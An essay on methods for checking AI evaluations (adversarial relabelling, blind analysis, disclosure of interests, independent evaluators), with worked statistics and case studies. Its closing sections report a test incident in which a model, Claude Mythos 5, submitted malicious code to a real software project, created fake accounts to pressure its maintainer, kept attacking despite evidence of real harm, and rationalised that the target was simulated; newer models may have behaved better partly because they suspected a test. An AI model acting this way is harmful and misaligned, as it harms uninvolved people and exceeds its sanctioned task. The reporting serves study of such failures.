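In an adversarial pass, someone tries to refute a builder's hypothesis, whereas a dated prediction shows that the hypothesis could have failed. For individual items, a second reader tries to overturn each positive label, for example by arguing that a transcript labeled flattering isn't. For a finding, a critic looks for rival explanations, runs controls that should show no effect, and repeats the analysis under other defensible choices.

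### Overturning a label

The second reader should be someone who did not make the first label and has no stake in the finding. For *HEART-Bench* (2026), a test of whether language models make decisions that fit a given character, four experts who had not helped to build the benchmark checked 176 multiple-choice questions. Three answered without seeing the official key, and all three matched it on 157 questions (89.2%). Two of the three matched it on the other 19, and the fourth expert reviewed those and kept the official answer every time. The fourth expert knew which answer was official, so the 157 blind agreements are stronger evidence.

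The reader needs the item, its context and the codebook, but not the name of the model or the condition. The first annotator's reasons can help the reader find the relevant passage, but they can also sway the reader's judgement. *AFVE-Bench* (2026), a test of how models revise their answers over several turns, has an adjudicator record a judgement before seeing the earlier labels. The adjudicator then sees those labels in random order, under the names X and Y, and makes a final decision, giving evidence and a reason.

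The team also needs a rule for when a positive result counts as overturned. In *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding*, Dunivin, Noori and colleagues (2026) had a language model label emails, then called the same model again to act as the critic. An email could contain several reasons for a label, so the critic was supposed to overturn the label only if none of them held up. Before the instructions stated this rule, the critic tended to reject a label over a single bad reason, and it sometimes still did afterwards.

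*Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) used a voting rule to check the labels of a medical-calculation benchmark. A language model reviewed each label five times, and the label counted as a likely error only if at least four reviews found a clinically significant mistake. A separate agent then recomputed the answer without seeing the old one. Requiring more votes to overturn a label protects more true positives but also leaves more false ones in place.

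### What a hostile pass does to the numbers

Suppose 100 of 1,000 transcripts are truly flattering. A first annotator with 90% sensitivity and specificity correctly flags 90 of them (true positives) and wrongly flags 90 of the other 900 (false positives). A hostile reader then removes 80% of the false positives and, by mistake, 10% of the true positives.

| | True positives | False positives | Precision | Recall | Reported rate |
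|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first pass | 90 | 90 | 50% | 90% | 18.0% |
| After the hostile pass | 81 | 18 | 82% | 81% | 9.9% |

Precision improves greatly at a modest cost in recall. Nobody looks again at the ten flattering transcripts that the first annotator missed.

The reported rate is almost exactly right, but only by luck, because the 18 remaining false positives nearly cancel the 19 missing true positives. If the true rate were 20%, the same two readers would report 17.8%, and if it were 2%, they would report 3.6%.

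Real critics can perform about this well. Dunivin and colleagues checked 60 positive labels by hand for each of six categories and found that 8% to 53% were wrong, depending on the category. They used the critic on the four worst categories. Their figures imply that it removed 67 of the 88 wrong labels (76%) and 12 of the 152 correct ones (8%). For the category about mentors' involvement in a project, however, it rejected seven of 28 correct labels (25%).

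These results may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers had used the same checked emails to work out which errors the critic should look for. They also estimated performance across the whole corpus, partly from a new random sample of 150 emails. F1, a score that combines precision and recall, rose by 0.04 to 0.25 in the four categories.

### The cost of reading only positives

The main objection to this practice is that it pushes results towards finding nothing, since, like the delusion researchers' check of flagged messages, it can only lower the count. It can also shrink real differences between groups. Let *s* be the first annotator's sensitivity and *f* the share of negative items flagged by mistake. If two groups' true rates differ by *D*, the first pass reports a gap of

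(*s* − *f*)*D*

If the hostile reader removes a share *t* of the true positives and a share *u* of the false ones, the gap becomes

(*s*(1 − *t*) − *f*(1 − *u*))*D*

With the numbers above, the hostile pass barely changes the gap, from 0.80*D* to 0.79*D*. But if the first annotator wrongly flags only 2% of negatives, a true gap of 20 points appears as 17.6 points after the first pass and 16.1 after the hostile one, because the group with more positives loses more correct labels. A hostile pass therefore does the most harm when the first labels were already good.

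An adversarial pass also removes only part of a false gap. The hopeful reader who compared two identical chatbots reported flattery rates of 24% and 18%, and the whole gap came from ambiguous items. If a hostile reader who can't tell the chatbots apart overturns half of the ambiguous positives, the rates fall to 17% and 14%. Half of the false gap remains because nobody re-reads the ambiguous items that the hopeful reader marked as negative. Blind relabelling of every item would remove the rest.

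A team that re-reads only one chatbot's positives can create a gap between two identical chatbots. In the worked example, they would score 9.9% and 18%.

There is still a good case for checking only the positive results when the analyst hopes to find them. A team that hopes to find flattery will mostly err by seeing too much of it, and those errors are all among the positives. Errors are also much easier to find there if the behaviour is rare. In the example, half of the flagged transcripts are mislabelled, compared with one in 82 of the unflagged ones. Missed cases don't matter if a team claims only that a behaviour occurs, but they do if it claims to know how common the behaviour is.

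A hostile reader should attack the labels that support what the team hopes to find. If a company wants to show that its chatbot rarely flatters, those are the "not flattering" labels.

The usual compromise is to check all the positives and a random share of the negatives. Tang, Blasingame and colleagues (2026), in *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias*, set out the method for programs that search medical records for a disease. If *N* items are negative, a reviewer reads *m* of them at random, and *c* turn out to be missed cases, then

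estimated missed cases = *cN*/*m*

If *a* of the flagged items are true positives, sensitivity is *a* / (*a* + *cN*/*m*). In the worked example, the first annotator left 820 transcripts unflagged. If a reviewer reads 164 of them and finds two missed cases, we estimate ten missed cases in all and a sensitivity of 90%. A team that forgot to scale up the two cases would report 90/92, or 98%. Tang and colleagues call this error partial verification bias.

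The estimate is rough because the sample is small. Its standard error is about six missed cases, and the reviewer has roughly a one in ten chance of finding none. The formula also assumes that the reviewer is always right, which is less plausible when judging flattery than when confirming a diagnosis from a full medical record.

### Attacking a finding

A critic of a finding needs the frozen labels, the codebook, the analysis plan and the code. The critic starts by listing rival explanations and working out what each one predicts. If one chatbot seems to flatter more, its users may have asked for praise more often, in which case the gap should disappear among neutral requests. Or its replies may be longer, in which case the gap should disappear when the critic counts flattery per sentence.

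The critic then runs controls that should show no effect, such as splitting one chatbot's transcripts at random and comparing the halves, or comparing the chatbots on labels for which the hypothesis predicts no difference. If annotators also rate the first chatbot as ruder and more confusing, they may just dislike it. The critic can also shuffle the chatbots' names across users 1,000 times and rerun the test each time. About 50 of those runs should be significant at the 5% level. If 200 are, the test is faulty, perhaps because it treats many messages from one user as independent.

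Finally, the critic repeats the analysis under other defensible combinations of choices, such as the 96 in the earlier flattery example. The critic should report every result, because picking the least favourable one would be as selective as picking the most favourable.

The team and the critic should agree beforehand on what would overturn the finding. They might agree to withdraw it if a rival explanation accounts for more than half of the gap, to suspend it if a control fails, and to call it fragile if a quarter of the alternative analyses reverse its direction. These thresholds are arbitrary, but setting them in advance stops either side from moving them.

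### Looking for errors before seeing the answer

People tend to check unwelcome or unexpected results harder, so a team may order an adversarial pass only when it dislikes what it found. Edge's *Blind Analysis* describes the same habit in physics. Some physicists avoid this with blind analysis, which hides the result until they have finished looking for mistakes.

In *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics*, Klein and Roodman think the most common bias in their field is probably "stopping bias", which means looking for mistakes only until the answer seems right. Four measurements of the speed of light made between 1930 and 1940 may be an example. They agreed with each other but differed from the later value by about 17 kilometres per second.

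Klein and Roodman also examined past measurements of four quantities in particle physics, such as the lifetime of the neutron. They compared each new measurement with the average accepted at the time and with the final average. Chi-squared, a measure of scatter, should be about 83 if the stated errors are right. It was 131 around the earlier averages and 250 around the final ones, so new results tended to be closer to the averages already published than to the final ones. This is only suggestive, because Klein and Roodman picked the four quantities, and experiments that shared a technique may also have shared its errors.

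Roodman argues in *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics* that agreement with earlier results or theory gives no real information about whether a measurement is internally correct. Taken literally, this is too strong, since a reading of 60 °C in a living room is a good reason to suspect the thermometer. But if researchers let such suspicions decide how long they keep checking, their results will move towards existing beliefs, and readers will mistake the agreement for new evidence.

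The KTeV experiment, which measured a small asymmetry in the decay of particles called kaons, hid its answer with a simple formula:

hidden value = (1 or −1) × true value + *C*

A random-number generator set the sign and the constant *C*, and the researchers saw neither. They could see how much a correction changed the result, but not in which direction. They had to reveal the sign early to finish estimating their uncertainties, but they kept the answer hidden until a week before announcing it. At another experiment, BABAR, colleagues review an analysis while the result is still hidden, so their criticism can't depend on whether they like the answer.

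The social psychologist Robert MacCoun and the physicist Saul Perlmutter have urged other fields to adopt the practice. In an interview with Stanford News (2015), MacCoun describes software that adds noise or a systematic shift to the results, or scrambles the labels. Bayesian Spectacles' *Flexible Yet Fair* notes that the practice requires at least two people: a data manager who hides the outcome and an analyst who plans the analysis.

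In the flattery study, the data manager could add a secret number to the gap between the chatbots. An analyst who sees a gap of 11 points doesn't know whether the real one is 6 or −3, so a good-looking number is no reason to stop looking for duplicate transcripts or damaged files. Klein and Roodman would let the team correct mistakes found after the secret number is revealed, as long as the team reports which corrections came later. MacCoun would have researchers report analyses done after that point as less credible.

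Blind analysis can't replace blind labelling. Klein and Roodman say that none of the methods they describe, and perhaps no blind method, works when people identify signals by inspecting events one at a time. People who label transcripts do this, and adding a secret number to the final gap doesn't keep their expectations from affecting the labels.

Hiding data can also delay a discovery. Klein and Roodman quote a physicist who concentrated on reducing background noise and missed a signal that had been visible from the first day. They recommend hiding as little as possible. MacCoun says researchers should test blind analysis as they would any other treatment, to measure its benefits and drawbacks.

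### Critics who expect to disagree

*How scientists fool themselves* lists working with academic rivals among the ways researchers try to reduce bias in data analysis. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a test together and say in advance what each of them expects. In a well-known example from 2001, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Ralph Hertwig, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter, tested their disagreement about when people judge two things together to be more common than one of them alone. Both accepted the results but still interpreted them differently.

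Researchers can also pay a "red team" to find faults before publication. The psychologist Nicholas Coles tried this in 2020, offering a reward for each serious problem that a neutral arbiter confirmed. The arbiter matters because critics paid per problem have a stake of their own and may pad their lists with trivial complaints. The trial showed that a red team is practical, but a single case without a comparison group can't show how much red teams improve research.

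A builder with no rival and no budget can at least "consider the opposite". In experiments published in 1984, the psychologists Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston asked some people to be as fair and unbiased as possible when judging evidence, and asked others to consider whether they would have judged the same study differently if it had found the opposite result. The second instruction reduced bias more. The participants judged social issues and other people's personalities, though, so the effect may be smaller for researchers who have spent a year on a corpus.

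### Language models as critics

Simply asking a model to look again may achieve nothing. In *Auxiliary uncertainty signals for LLM-assisted systematic review screening* (2026), a model selecting papers for medical reviews rechecked those it was unsure of, about 22% on average, and changed none of its decisions.

A model told to refute an argument can do better. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a set of methods for economic theory, describes a second model that tried to refute the first model's arguments and overturned three claims the author had believed. Some objections are wrong, so users have to check the algebra behind each one themselves. The two studies used different tasks, so they don't show how much of the difference in results came from the instructions.

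A high rejection rate doesn't show that such a critic is good, because one that rejected everything would score 100%. Readers also need to know how many real findings it threw out. In *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), hostile model reviewers rejected about 79% of some 171 suspected software security flaws, and 25 of 30 in two later campaigns that tested the finished procedure. *ARBITRA* (2026), a system that finds descriptions of hacking techniques in security reports, suggests that real findings can be lost. When its developers replaced a structured debate between models with a single verifying model, the verifier mostly lost true positives, and it became even more sceptical when the documents were noisy.

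*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) contains the most detailed audit of a model critic. One model answered medical questions, and a second, the critic, compared each claim in the answers with official heart-disease guidelines. The critic rejected 606 claims. The researchers checked these by hand and found that only 284 (47%) were real errors. Another 235 were the critic's mistakes, and the other 87 reflected differences between sources or guideline versions.

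A single run caught 36% to 41% of the real errors, while three runs together caught 71% to 80%. A doctor reviewed 100 accepted claims without knowing the critic's verdicts, and the researchers estimated that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong. The system then rewrote the claims the critic had rejected. This reduced real errors in the final answers to 1.7%, but the rewriting had introduced 35% of the remaining errors. A team that lets a critic automatically change labels also risks introducing new errors.

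Two models may share a blind spot, particularly if they come from the same family, so a mechanical test is a useful addition where one exists. In *A Word-Level Digital Reader of the Prasthānatrayī with Śaṅkara's Bhāṣya*, Maharaj (2026) had a model divide 36,881 Sanskrit words into their parts and used a separate pass to try to refute each division. A program then checked that the parts joined back into the original word under the rules of Sanskrit. No such test exists for flattery, so a person has to check a sample of the critic's decisions.

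### Experts who audit a model's objections

*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) includes adversarial review in its benchmark, which tests whether AI systems can spot false claims in long research reports. PhD-level specialists first labelled claims in their own fields. The researchers had hidden 143 claims with known answers among the rest, and the specialists got only 60.8% of them right.

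The researchers then used a procedure they call "audit-then-score". A model checks the same claims and must give evidence wherever it disagrees with the current label. An expert compares that evidence with the reasons for the current label and decides whether to change the label. The researchers score the model only after this review. Over three rounds of audits with increasingly strong models, the experts' accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 80.4%, 85.3% and 90.9%.

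The experts did not always defer to the model. In the first audit round, the published percentages correspond to 32 hidden claims on which the model corrected a mistaken expert and only four on which it misled an expert who had been right. On 19 others, experts rejected the model's wrong objection. On 16, the expert and the model were both wrong at the end of the round. If they had made the same mistake, there was no disagreement to audit, just as nobody re-reads the ten missed transcripts in the worked example.

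The hidden test may exaggerate the improvement. The researchers inserted errors into 120 of the 143 claims, so someone who rejected every claim would have scored 84%. Part of the rise could therefore reflect growing suspicion, although the experts did not reject everything and judged only 27% of the unaltered claims to be unsupported. The study also had no comparison group of experts who re-read the claims without a model's help, so it can't separate the benefit of the objections from the benefit of a second look.

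Audit-then-score also conflicts with freezing the labels before analysis, because it changes labels in response to a model's results. Every accepted objection makes a label agree with the model that raised it, so that model's score can only rise. Huang and colleagues' own system, DeepFact-Eval, raised the objections in the last two rounds and then came first on the benchmark, scoring 83.4% with GPT-4.1, compared with 69.1% for the best rival. The audits alone are unlikely to explain a lead that large, and another system that raised objections in the first round scored only 68.8%. But most rivals never had a chance to challenge a label.

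A test on SciFact, an older set of scientific claims, has the same weakness. DeepFact-Eval disagreed with 29 of the 188 labels. After re-examining those 29, the researchers raised the tool's estimated accuracy from 84.6% to 94.7%. They did not re-examine the 159 labels the tool had agreed with, some of which may also be wrong.

Versioning resolves part of the conflict. Huang and colleagues keep dated snapshots and a changelog, and tie each reported score to a version. They also plan a fresh expert audit whenever changes exceed 5% of the labels, in case the benchmark has drifted towards the reasoning style of the models that challenged it. Randomly auditing agreements as well as disagreements would address this bias more directly.

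*LongBanana* (2026), a benchmark for image generators, shows how a team can audit its labels before freezing them. Its reviewers made 46,700 labels, checked a random 5,604 and corrected 3.34% of those. They then checked labels related to the errors they had found, and froze the set. The corrections changed no system's score by more than 0.9 percentage points and did not change the ranking of the ten systems. But the reviewers corrected only 1.3% of all labels, so if the random sample was representative, more than half of the errors probably remain.

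### Authors who attack their own work

Some builders have nobody else to check their results. Kwon, who worked alone on FACTWASH, ended the paper with a table of 24 claims and the evidence for each. Kwon marked nine as shown, eight as not shown, three as retracted and four as not claimed. One retracted claim was a single recall figure for the tool, which Kwon withdrew because it counted invented facts that the tool was never meant to catch.

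The "not claimed" rows are meant to stop readers from drawing the wrong conclusion. For example, FACTWASH flagged five of eight memories that a commercial system had stored from hearsay. Kwon says this fraction doesn't measure how often the system turns hearsay into fact, because about one flag in four is a false alarm and the tool also misses cases.

Kwon also tested whether the tool's crude text matching explained its failures, since a better matching method would have been the obvious next thing to build. Of 12 known misses, Kwon traced ten to gaps in the word lists and at most one to the matching. The project had also twice published figures that no longer matched its data, so Kwon wrote a program that recalculates every figure in the project's public description, then deliberately broke the tool to confirm that the program would detect it.

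This is unusually thorough, but an author can only list the doubts that occur to them. According to one row of the table, a language model has not been shown to be a better detector than FACTWASH on real memories. In that comparison, FACTWASH caught 95% of the bad memories and the two models caught 30% and 50%. The row lists the caveat that Kwon tried only one set of instructions and two models, but it omits that the memories appear to come from the set Kwon used to choose the tool's thresholds, which would give FACTWASH an advantage. An outside critic would probably have asked about that first.

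## Disclosure, reflexivity statements and outside evaluators

Kwon's table of doubts came from the person who built the tool, and researchers disagree about whether that kind of candour is enough.

Some think disclosure lets readers adjust for a researcher's preconceptions. Kirsti Malterud, a Norwegian doctor and methodologist, argued in *Qualitative research* (2001) that preconceptions are not the same as bias unless the researcher fails to mention them. Savolainen, Casey and colleagues (2023) disagree in *Positionality and Its Problems*, arguing that a claim's soundness doesn't depend on who makes it, and that scientists control bias through their methods and by criticising each other's work. In *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, Bansal and Maini (2025) examine companies that both sell training data and rank models, and argue that different organisations should do the training and the evaluating.

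### How disclosure affects advisers and readers

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested whether people can adjust for a conflict of interest once they know about it. Students estimated the value of jars of coins they saw briefly from a distance. Each got advice from another student who had examined the jars up close. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate and others when it was high. The researchers told only some of the estimators that their adviser gained from high estimates.

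| What the adviser was paid for | Average advice | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate estimates | $16 | $14 |
| High estimates, not disclosed | $20 | $17 |
| High estimates, disclosed | $24 | $18 |

Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice by about $6 instead of $3, but their advisers had raised it by another $4, so the discount was too small. Disclosure left the estimators with less money and the advisers with more.

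The researchers suggested that advisers may give higher advice because they expect it to be discounted, or because they feel freer to exaggerate once the other person has been warned. A follow-up, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), found support for both reasons. It also found that people discounted biased advice better when they saw unbiased advice beside it.

Disclosure doesn't always cause harm. In *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps* (2013), Ismayilov and Potters found deception and mistrust equally common with and without disclosure in a different advice experiment. Their advisers did not consider deception more acceptable after disclosing. Disclosure can even help when people can choose whether to have a conflict. Sah and Loewenstein (2014) report in *Nothing to Declare* that advisers who had to disclose conflicts tended to avoid them. An evaluator can avoid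 a conflict by turning down a sponsor, but not when the conflict comes from a claim they published five years ago.

Two studies suggest that expert readers don't adjust well either. For *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), Kesselheim and colleagues showed 269 doctors summaries of invented drug trials. The doctors trusted trials less when the summary named a company as the funder, and they marked down rigorous trials as much as weak ones. In *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (2019), John, Loewenstein and colleagues gave some of a medical journal's reviewers the authors' disclosures. The disclosures had no detectable effect on the reviewers' ratings of the manuscripts.

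Given the 2011 result, builders could publish an outsider's labels beside their own. Readers would then see how much the two sets differ and wouldn't have to guess how far to trust the builders' labels.

### The dispute over reflexivity statements

A disclosure usually lists facts such as funding. A reflexivity or positionality statement also describes the researcher's background and beliefs, and how these may have shaped the work.

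The philosopher Sandra Harding gave an influential argument for this kind of self-examination in *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology* (1992). She argues that the usual idea of objectivity is too weak, because scientists who check each other's work can notice values on which they differ, but not assumptions that the whole field shares. Her "strong objectivity" requires researchers to examine themselves as critically as they examine their subject, and to start some of their questions from the lives of people the field has left out. In the delusion study, this might mean asking the 19 users whether they would call the flagged messages delusional.

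Savolainen and colleagues object that researchers can't write a credible account of their own biases, because the same biases shape the account. They also consider such statements unnecessary, since removing bias is a collective task. In their view, the statements are harmful if they encourage readers to judge the author instead of the argument. A statement can also reveal who wrote the paper, which undermines anonymous peer review.

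The first objection is strong. Rosenthal's students learned that the "dull" rats were ordinary and still insisted that their own rat was dull. But Harding's point about shared assumptions also holds, because two annotators with the same blind spot will have a high kappa. Reflexive researchers may notice that everyone on the team has the same training and recruit someone who doesn't. Unlike a paragraph about the team's training, this changes the labels. The dispute is mostly about principle, and neither side offers measurements of whether reflexivity statements help readers judge results more accurately.

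### Whether an intellectual interest is a conflict

Bero and Grundy (2016) argue in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* that beliefs, experience and theoretical commitments shouldn't be classed with financial interests. Researchers can't give up having a point of view the way they can give up a consulting fee. If everyone has a conflict, the term no longer identifies the cases that need action, and financial ties get less attention. The usual remedy, standing aside, would also exclude people because of what they know or who they are. Bero and Grundy instead propose handling these interests through reflexivity and by including people with different views.

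In *Dangers of neglecting non-financial conflicts of interest in health and medicine*, Wiersma, Kerridge and Lipworth (2018) respond that non-financial interests can also distort judgement and do harm. They add that financial and non-financial motives are often hard to separate. A researcher who becomes known for discovering a dangerous behaviour may later receive grants to study it.

*The Vexing Problem of Guidelines and Conflict of Interest* (Guyatt et al., 2010) describes rules adopted by the American College of Chest Physicians. Under these rules, experts had a primary intellectual conflict if they wrote an original study bearing directly on a recommendation. They could contribute evidence but could not take part in the final decision. An AI team could do the same without settling what to call the interest. For example, the person who first claimed that a chatbot flatters its users could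 explain the codebook to the annotators, and someone else could decide the disputed labels.

### Writing a statement that readers can use

A vague statement for the flattery study might read: "The authors have a long-standing interest in AI safety and acknowledge that their perspectives may have influenced the analysis." This is true of nearly everyone in the field and gives readers no information they can use.

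A useful statement would name the stake: "The first author wrote in 2025 that chatbot A flatters users more than chatbot B, and has a grant to study the problem." It would then list the decisions this stake could have affected and describe how the team checked each one. The entries below are invented.

| Decision | How the stake could have affected it | Check and result |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing transcripts | The first author knew which chatbot wrote each one | The team used every conversation from March and excluded none |
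| Labelling | The first author expected more flattery from A | Two outsiders relabelled everything blind, and the gap fell from six points to three |
| Setting the threshold for flattery | The team had seen pilot results | The gap is two to four points at the three thresholds considered |
| Defining flattery | The first author wrote the definition alone | No check |

The last row is worth including because it shows an outside critic where to start. A table like this also answers part of Savolainen and colleagues' objection, since readers don't have to trust the author's self-knowledge. They can check whether the outsiders' labels exist and whether the gap is three points. But the author still chooses which decisions to list.

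### What outsiders gain and lose

An outside evaluator has no earlier claim about the corpus to defend and no product to sell, but is still not neutral. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, reviewed about 100 critical studies and concluded that no benchmark is neutral, because technical choices always involve judgements about what matters. Using an outside evaluator replaces one set of interests with another, which helps most when the new evaluator has no preferred answer.

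Outside evaluators often know less about the material, so they may miss errors or use a model badly. They also need the developer's permission to see unreleased models, internal reasoning or private logs. Those who depend on a developer's fees have a reason to keep the developer happy, and unpaid evaluators may still worry about losing access.

### FrontierMath and OpenAI

FrontierMath is a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI released in November 2024. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch AI disclosed the same day that OpenAI had supported the benchmark. In January 2025, a user of the forum LessWrong complained that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's support.

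Epoch AI's Tamay Besiroglu called the lack of openness a mistake and said a contract had prevented the group from disclosing its partnership with OpenAI until around the time of o3's launch. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions. It had agreed verbally not to train on them, and nobody produced evidence that it broke the agreement. But a developer that can read the problems can still learn what kind of mathematics to train its models on.

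Epoch AI then published the terms. OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned, and Epoch AI would withhold the solutions to 50 of them. A set that small can reveal only a large advantage. If a model solves about a quarter of the problems, the gap between its scores on the 250 shared problems and the 50 held-out ones must reach roughly 13 points to be statistically significant.

Epoch AI also ran its own tests, and in April 2025 it measured the released version of o3 at about 10%. The released model differed from the one tested in December, and Epoch AI used a newer set of problems and probably less computing power, so this result did not show that OpenAI had misreported its own. For the harder Tier 4, released in July 2025, Epoch AI disclosed OpenAI's funding and access and kept the solutions to 20 of the 50 problems from the company. It made this disclosure earlier than before and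 held out a larger share, but OpenAI still paid for the test and saw part of it.

### Companies that sell data and rank models

Bansal and Maini analyse a less visible conflict. Scale AI sells training data to developers and also runs SEAL, a set of leaderboards with private questions. Keeping the questions private makes it harder for developers to train on them, but also prevents outsiders from inspecting them. A company with both roles has an incentive to write tests that suit its clients' models. Even if it doesn't do this, the annotators who wrote a client's training examples may later prefer answers that resemble their own.

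Bansal and Maini simulated the second problem with language models in place of people. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had similar ratings at the time, played the annotators of two companies. Each answered 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained one copy of a Mistral model on each set of answers. Both GPT-4o and Claude then judged the two trained models on 805 new requests. Neither trained model had been given any information about the test.

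| Judge | Preferred the model trained on GPT-4o's answers | Preferred the model trained on Claude's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 407 (50.7%) | 396 (49.3%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 314 (39.1%) | 489 (60.9%) |

Each judge ranked its own trainee first. GPT-4o's trainee led by 7 Elo points when GPT-4o was the judge and trailed by 81 under the other judge.

Bansal and Maini report a self-bias of 12.9% for GPT-4o and 10.5% for Claude, but both percentages come from the same difference of 93 votes, divided by different totals. The experiment can't show how much of the bias comes from each judge. Nearly all of it is Claude's if the two trained models are equally good, but all of it is GPT-4o's if the Claude-trained model really gives the better answer 61% of the time. The experiment also can't show how strongly human annotators would favour their own style, and Bansal and Maini say they don't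 see the effect in SEAL's rankings.

They ask evaluators to publish a "Financial Incentive Statement" and suggest internal barriers like those between departments of a bank. Listing an affiliation alone leaves much out, as their own paper shows. It lists Maini under both a university and DatologyAI, a company that curates training data, but doesn't discuss whether that company has an interest in how readers see its competitors.

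### Private questions with a public design

In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues propose a compromise: keep a benchmark's content private and publish its design. The content includes material such as questions and answer keys, while the design covers what the benchmark is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so.

Their template is the SAT, the American college admissions test. Its owner keeps current questions secret but publishes specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. They compare it with four AI benchmarks. The US government's face-recognition tests use secret images and are run by an institute with no commercial stake. Stanford's HELM publishes almost everything, so developers can train on the published material. SEAL keeps its questions and much of its design secret. Chatbot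 Arena, where users vote between two anonymous models, publishes its rules, but Meta reportedly tested 27 versions of a model there and published only the strongest.

Supporters of full openness object that any hidden part of a test can conceal bias and favours people with inside access. They would deal with leaked questions by continually writing new ones. Supporters of full secrecy think that even publishing the design invites developers to game the test. Truong and colleagues reply that keeping the questions private protects the scores, while publishing the design lets outsiders criticise the test.

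The proposal is unclear about whether the rule for combining scores should be public. Truong and colleagues count it as content, which should be private, but they also want scoring methods to be public. More seriously, readers can't detect a badly chosen question or a biased label from a public design. Unless someone other than the builder reads the private items, readers have to take the builder's word for them.

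### A simulation of evaluators that charge developers

Several of the same researchers later simulated a market to study such choices. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) models six AI developers, an evaluator, a regulator, the media, funders and 51 customer groups over 40 monthly rounds. Either language models or fixed rules made the strategic decisions for developers, funders and the regulator, depending on the run.

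Their main result complicates the earlier proposal. They measured the gap between each benchmark's score and the satisfaction of the customers whose needs the benchmark best matched. In the runs with language models, private questions narrowed the gap on 10 of 13 benchmarks but widened it on the other three. The simulated private test of clinical reasoning, for example, gave extra credit for general reasoning, at which the developers' models were already strong. The researchers chose by hand how the private tests differed from the public ones, so the simulation shows that private questions can widen the gap, but not how often they do.

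In a smaller study, Dave and colleagues let the evaluator charge developers. They assumed that a developer could pay to submit up to 12 versions of a model each round, or ten when a language model made the decision, and that the leaderboard kept the best score. Paying developers also received early information about how new benchmarks would be scored. Some developers had a parent company that could cover the fees. The researchers removed the usual reporting delay, which gave extra submissions the greatest possible effect.

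Dave and colleagues measured market concentration by adding up the squares of the developers' market shares, which gives 1 for a monopoly and about 0.17 for six equal firms. Charging raised concentration by 0.041 on average in 30 rule-based runs, but a change that large could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.20). In two runs with language models, concentration fell by 0.019 and 0.039. They say that neither effect on concentration is established. The gap between scores and customer satisfaction grew slightly in both language-model runs, by 0.011 and 0.008.

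Even a larger simulation of this kind would leave out the most familiar worry about paid evaluators, which is that they mark paying customers more generously. The simulated evaluator collects fees, but none of the listed changes makes it favour the developers who pay them. The model also omits disclosure rules and any loss of reputation for an evaluator that people distrust. It tests the effects of letting developers buy extra attempts and early information.

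### Two accounts of one test incident

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute found that models in one of its cybersecurity tests had acted against real people. In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The institute, which had designed the test, and Anthropic, which had built the model, both published analyses on 23 October.

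Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) draws on transcripts of the nine runs, out of 43, in which the model took unsanctioned actions. The company studied the most serious transcript in depth and then the other eight. Arghire (2026) reported in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* that the company considered the behaviour severe.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, the institute's researchers (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) also replayed the incident with simulated tools that could not reach the internet. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include more and more evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. When asked directly, the model usually said, given enough of this evidence, that an attack would harm someone. But when it resumed the task, it continued the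 attack in every observed sample, even with 16 such edits. After the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in three of 25 samples.

The researchers conclude that the evidence supports "motivated reasoning", in which the model wrongly persuades itself that its approach is acceptable. For example, it often claimed that the maintainer must be simulated because the project contained a file for AI coding assistants, although many human programmers use such assistants. The researchers compiled the list of 15 invalid justifications themselves and had also built the test whose realism was in question, so an outsider's labels for those justifications would be a useful check.

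Both organisations acknowledged contributing to what happened. Cyber Daily reported that the institute said it had misconfigured the tasks so that they had no apparent solution, which pushed the models towards more extreme methods. It had also assumed it did not need to forbid social engineering, meaning attempts to manipulate people. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Anthropic said that failures in both security controls and the model's behaviour had contributed. Its October account notes that the institute had deliberately enabled internet access and that the model was running without its usual cyber safeguards.

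The two accounts agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they suspected a test. Järviniemi and colleagues think suspicion may partly explain the improvement in one newer model, Opus 5.5, whose reasoning showed more awareness that it might be under evaluation. They also suggest that Mythos 5's training may have carried over less well to long tasks than to direct questions, but say testing this would require detailed information about the training process, which Anthropic has and the institute doesn't.

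Anthropic describes the institute's report as independent, but the institute says the two groups worked closely, shared findings and agreed on who could read the unredacted transcripts. The agreement between their findings is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the groups had had no contact. The institute is giving the transcripts to METR, an outside evaluation organisation, for a separate review.

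### Current standards for independence

In 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of third-party evaluators, proposed minimum conditions for independent evaluation. According to Dave and colleagues, the conditions cover access to models, payment that depends on the outcome, and when evaluators should stand aside. Banning outcome-based payment removes the most direct incentive, but an evaluator paid a flat fee may still want to be hired again.

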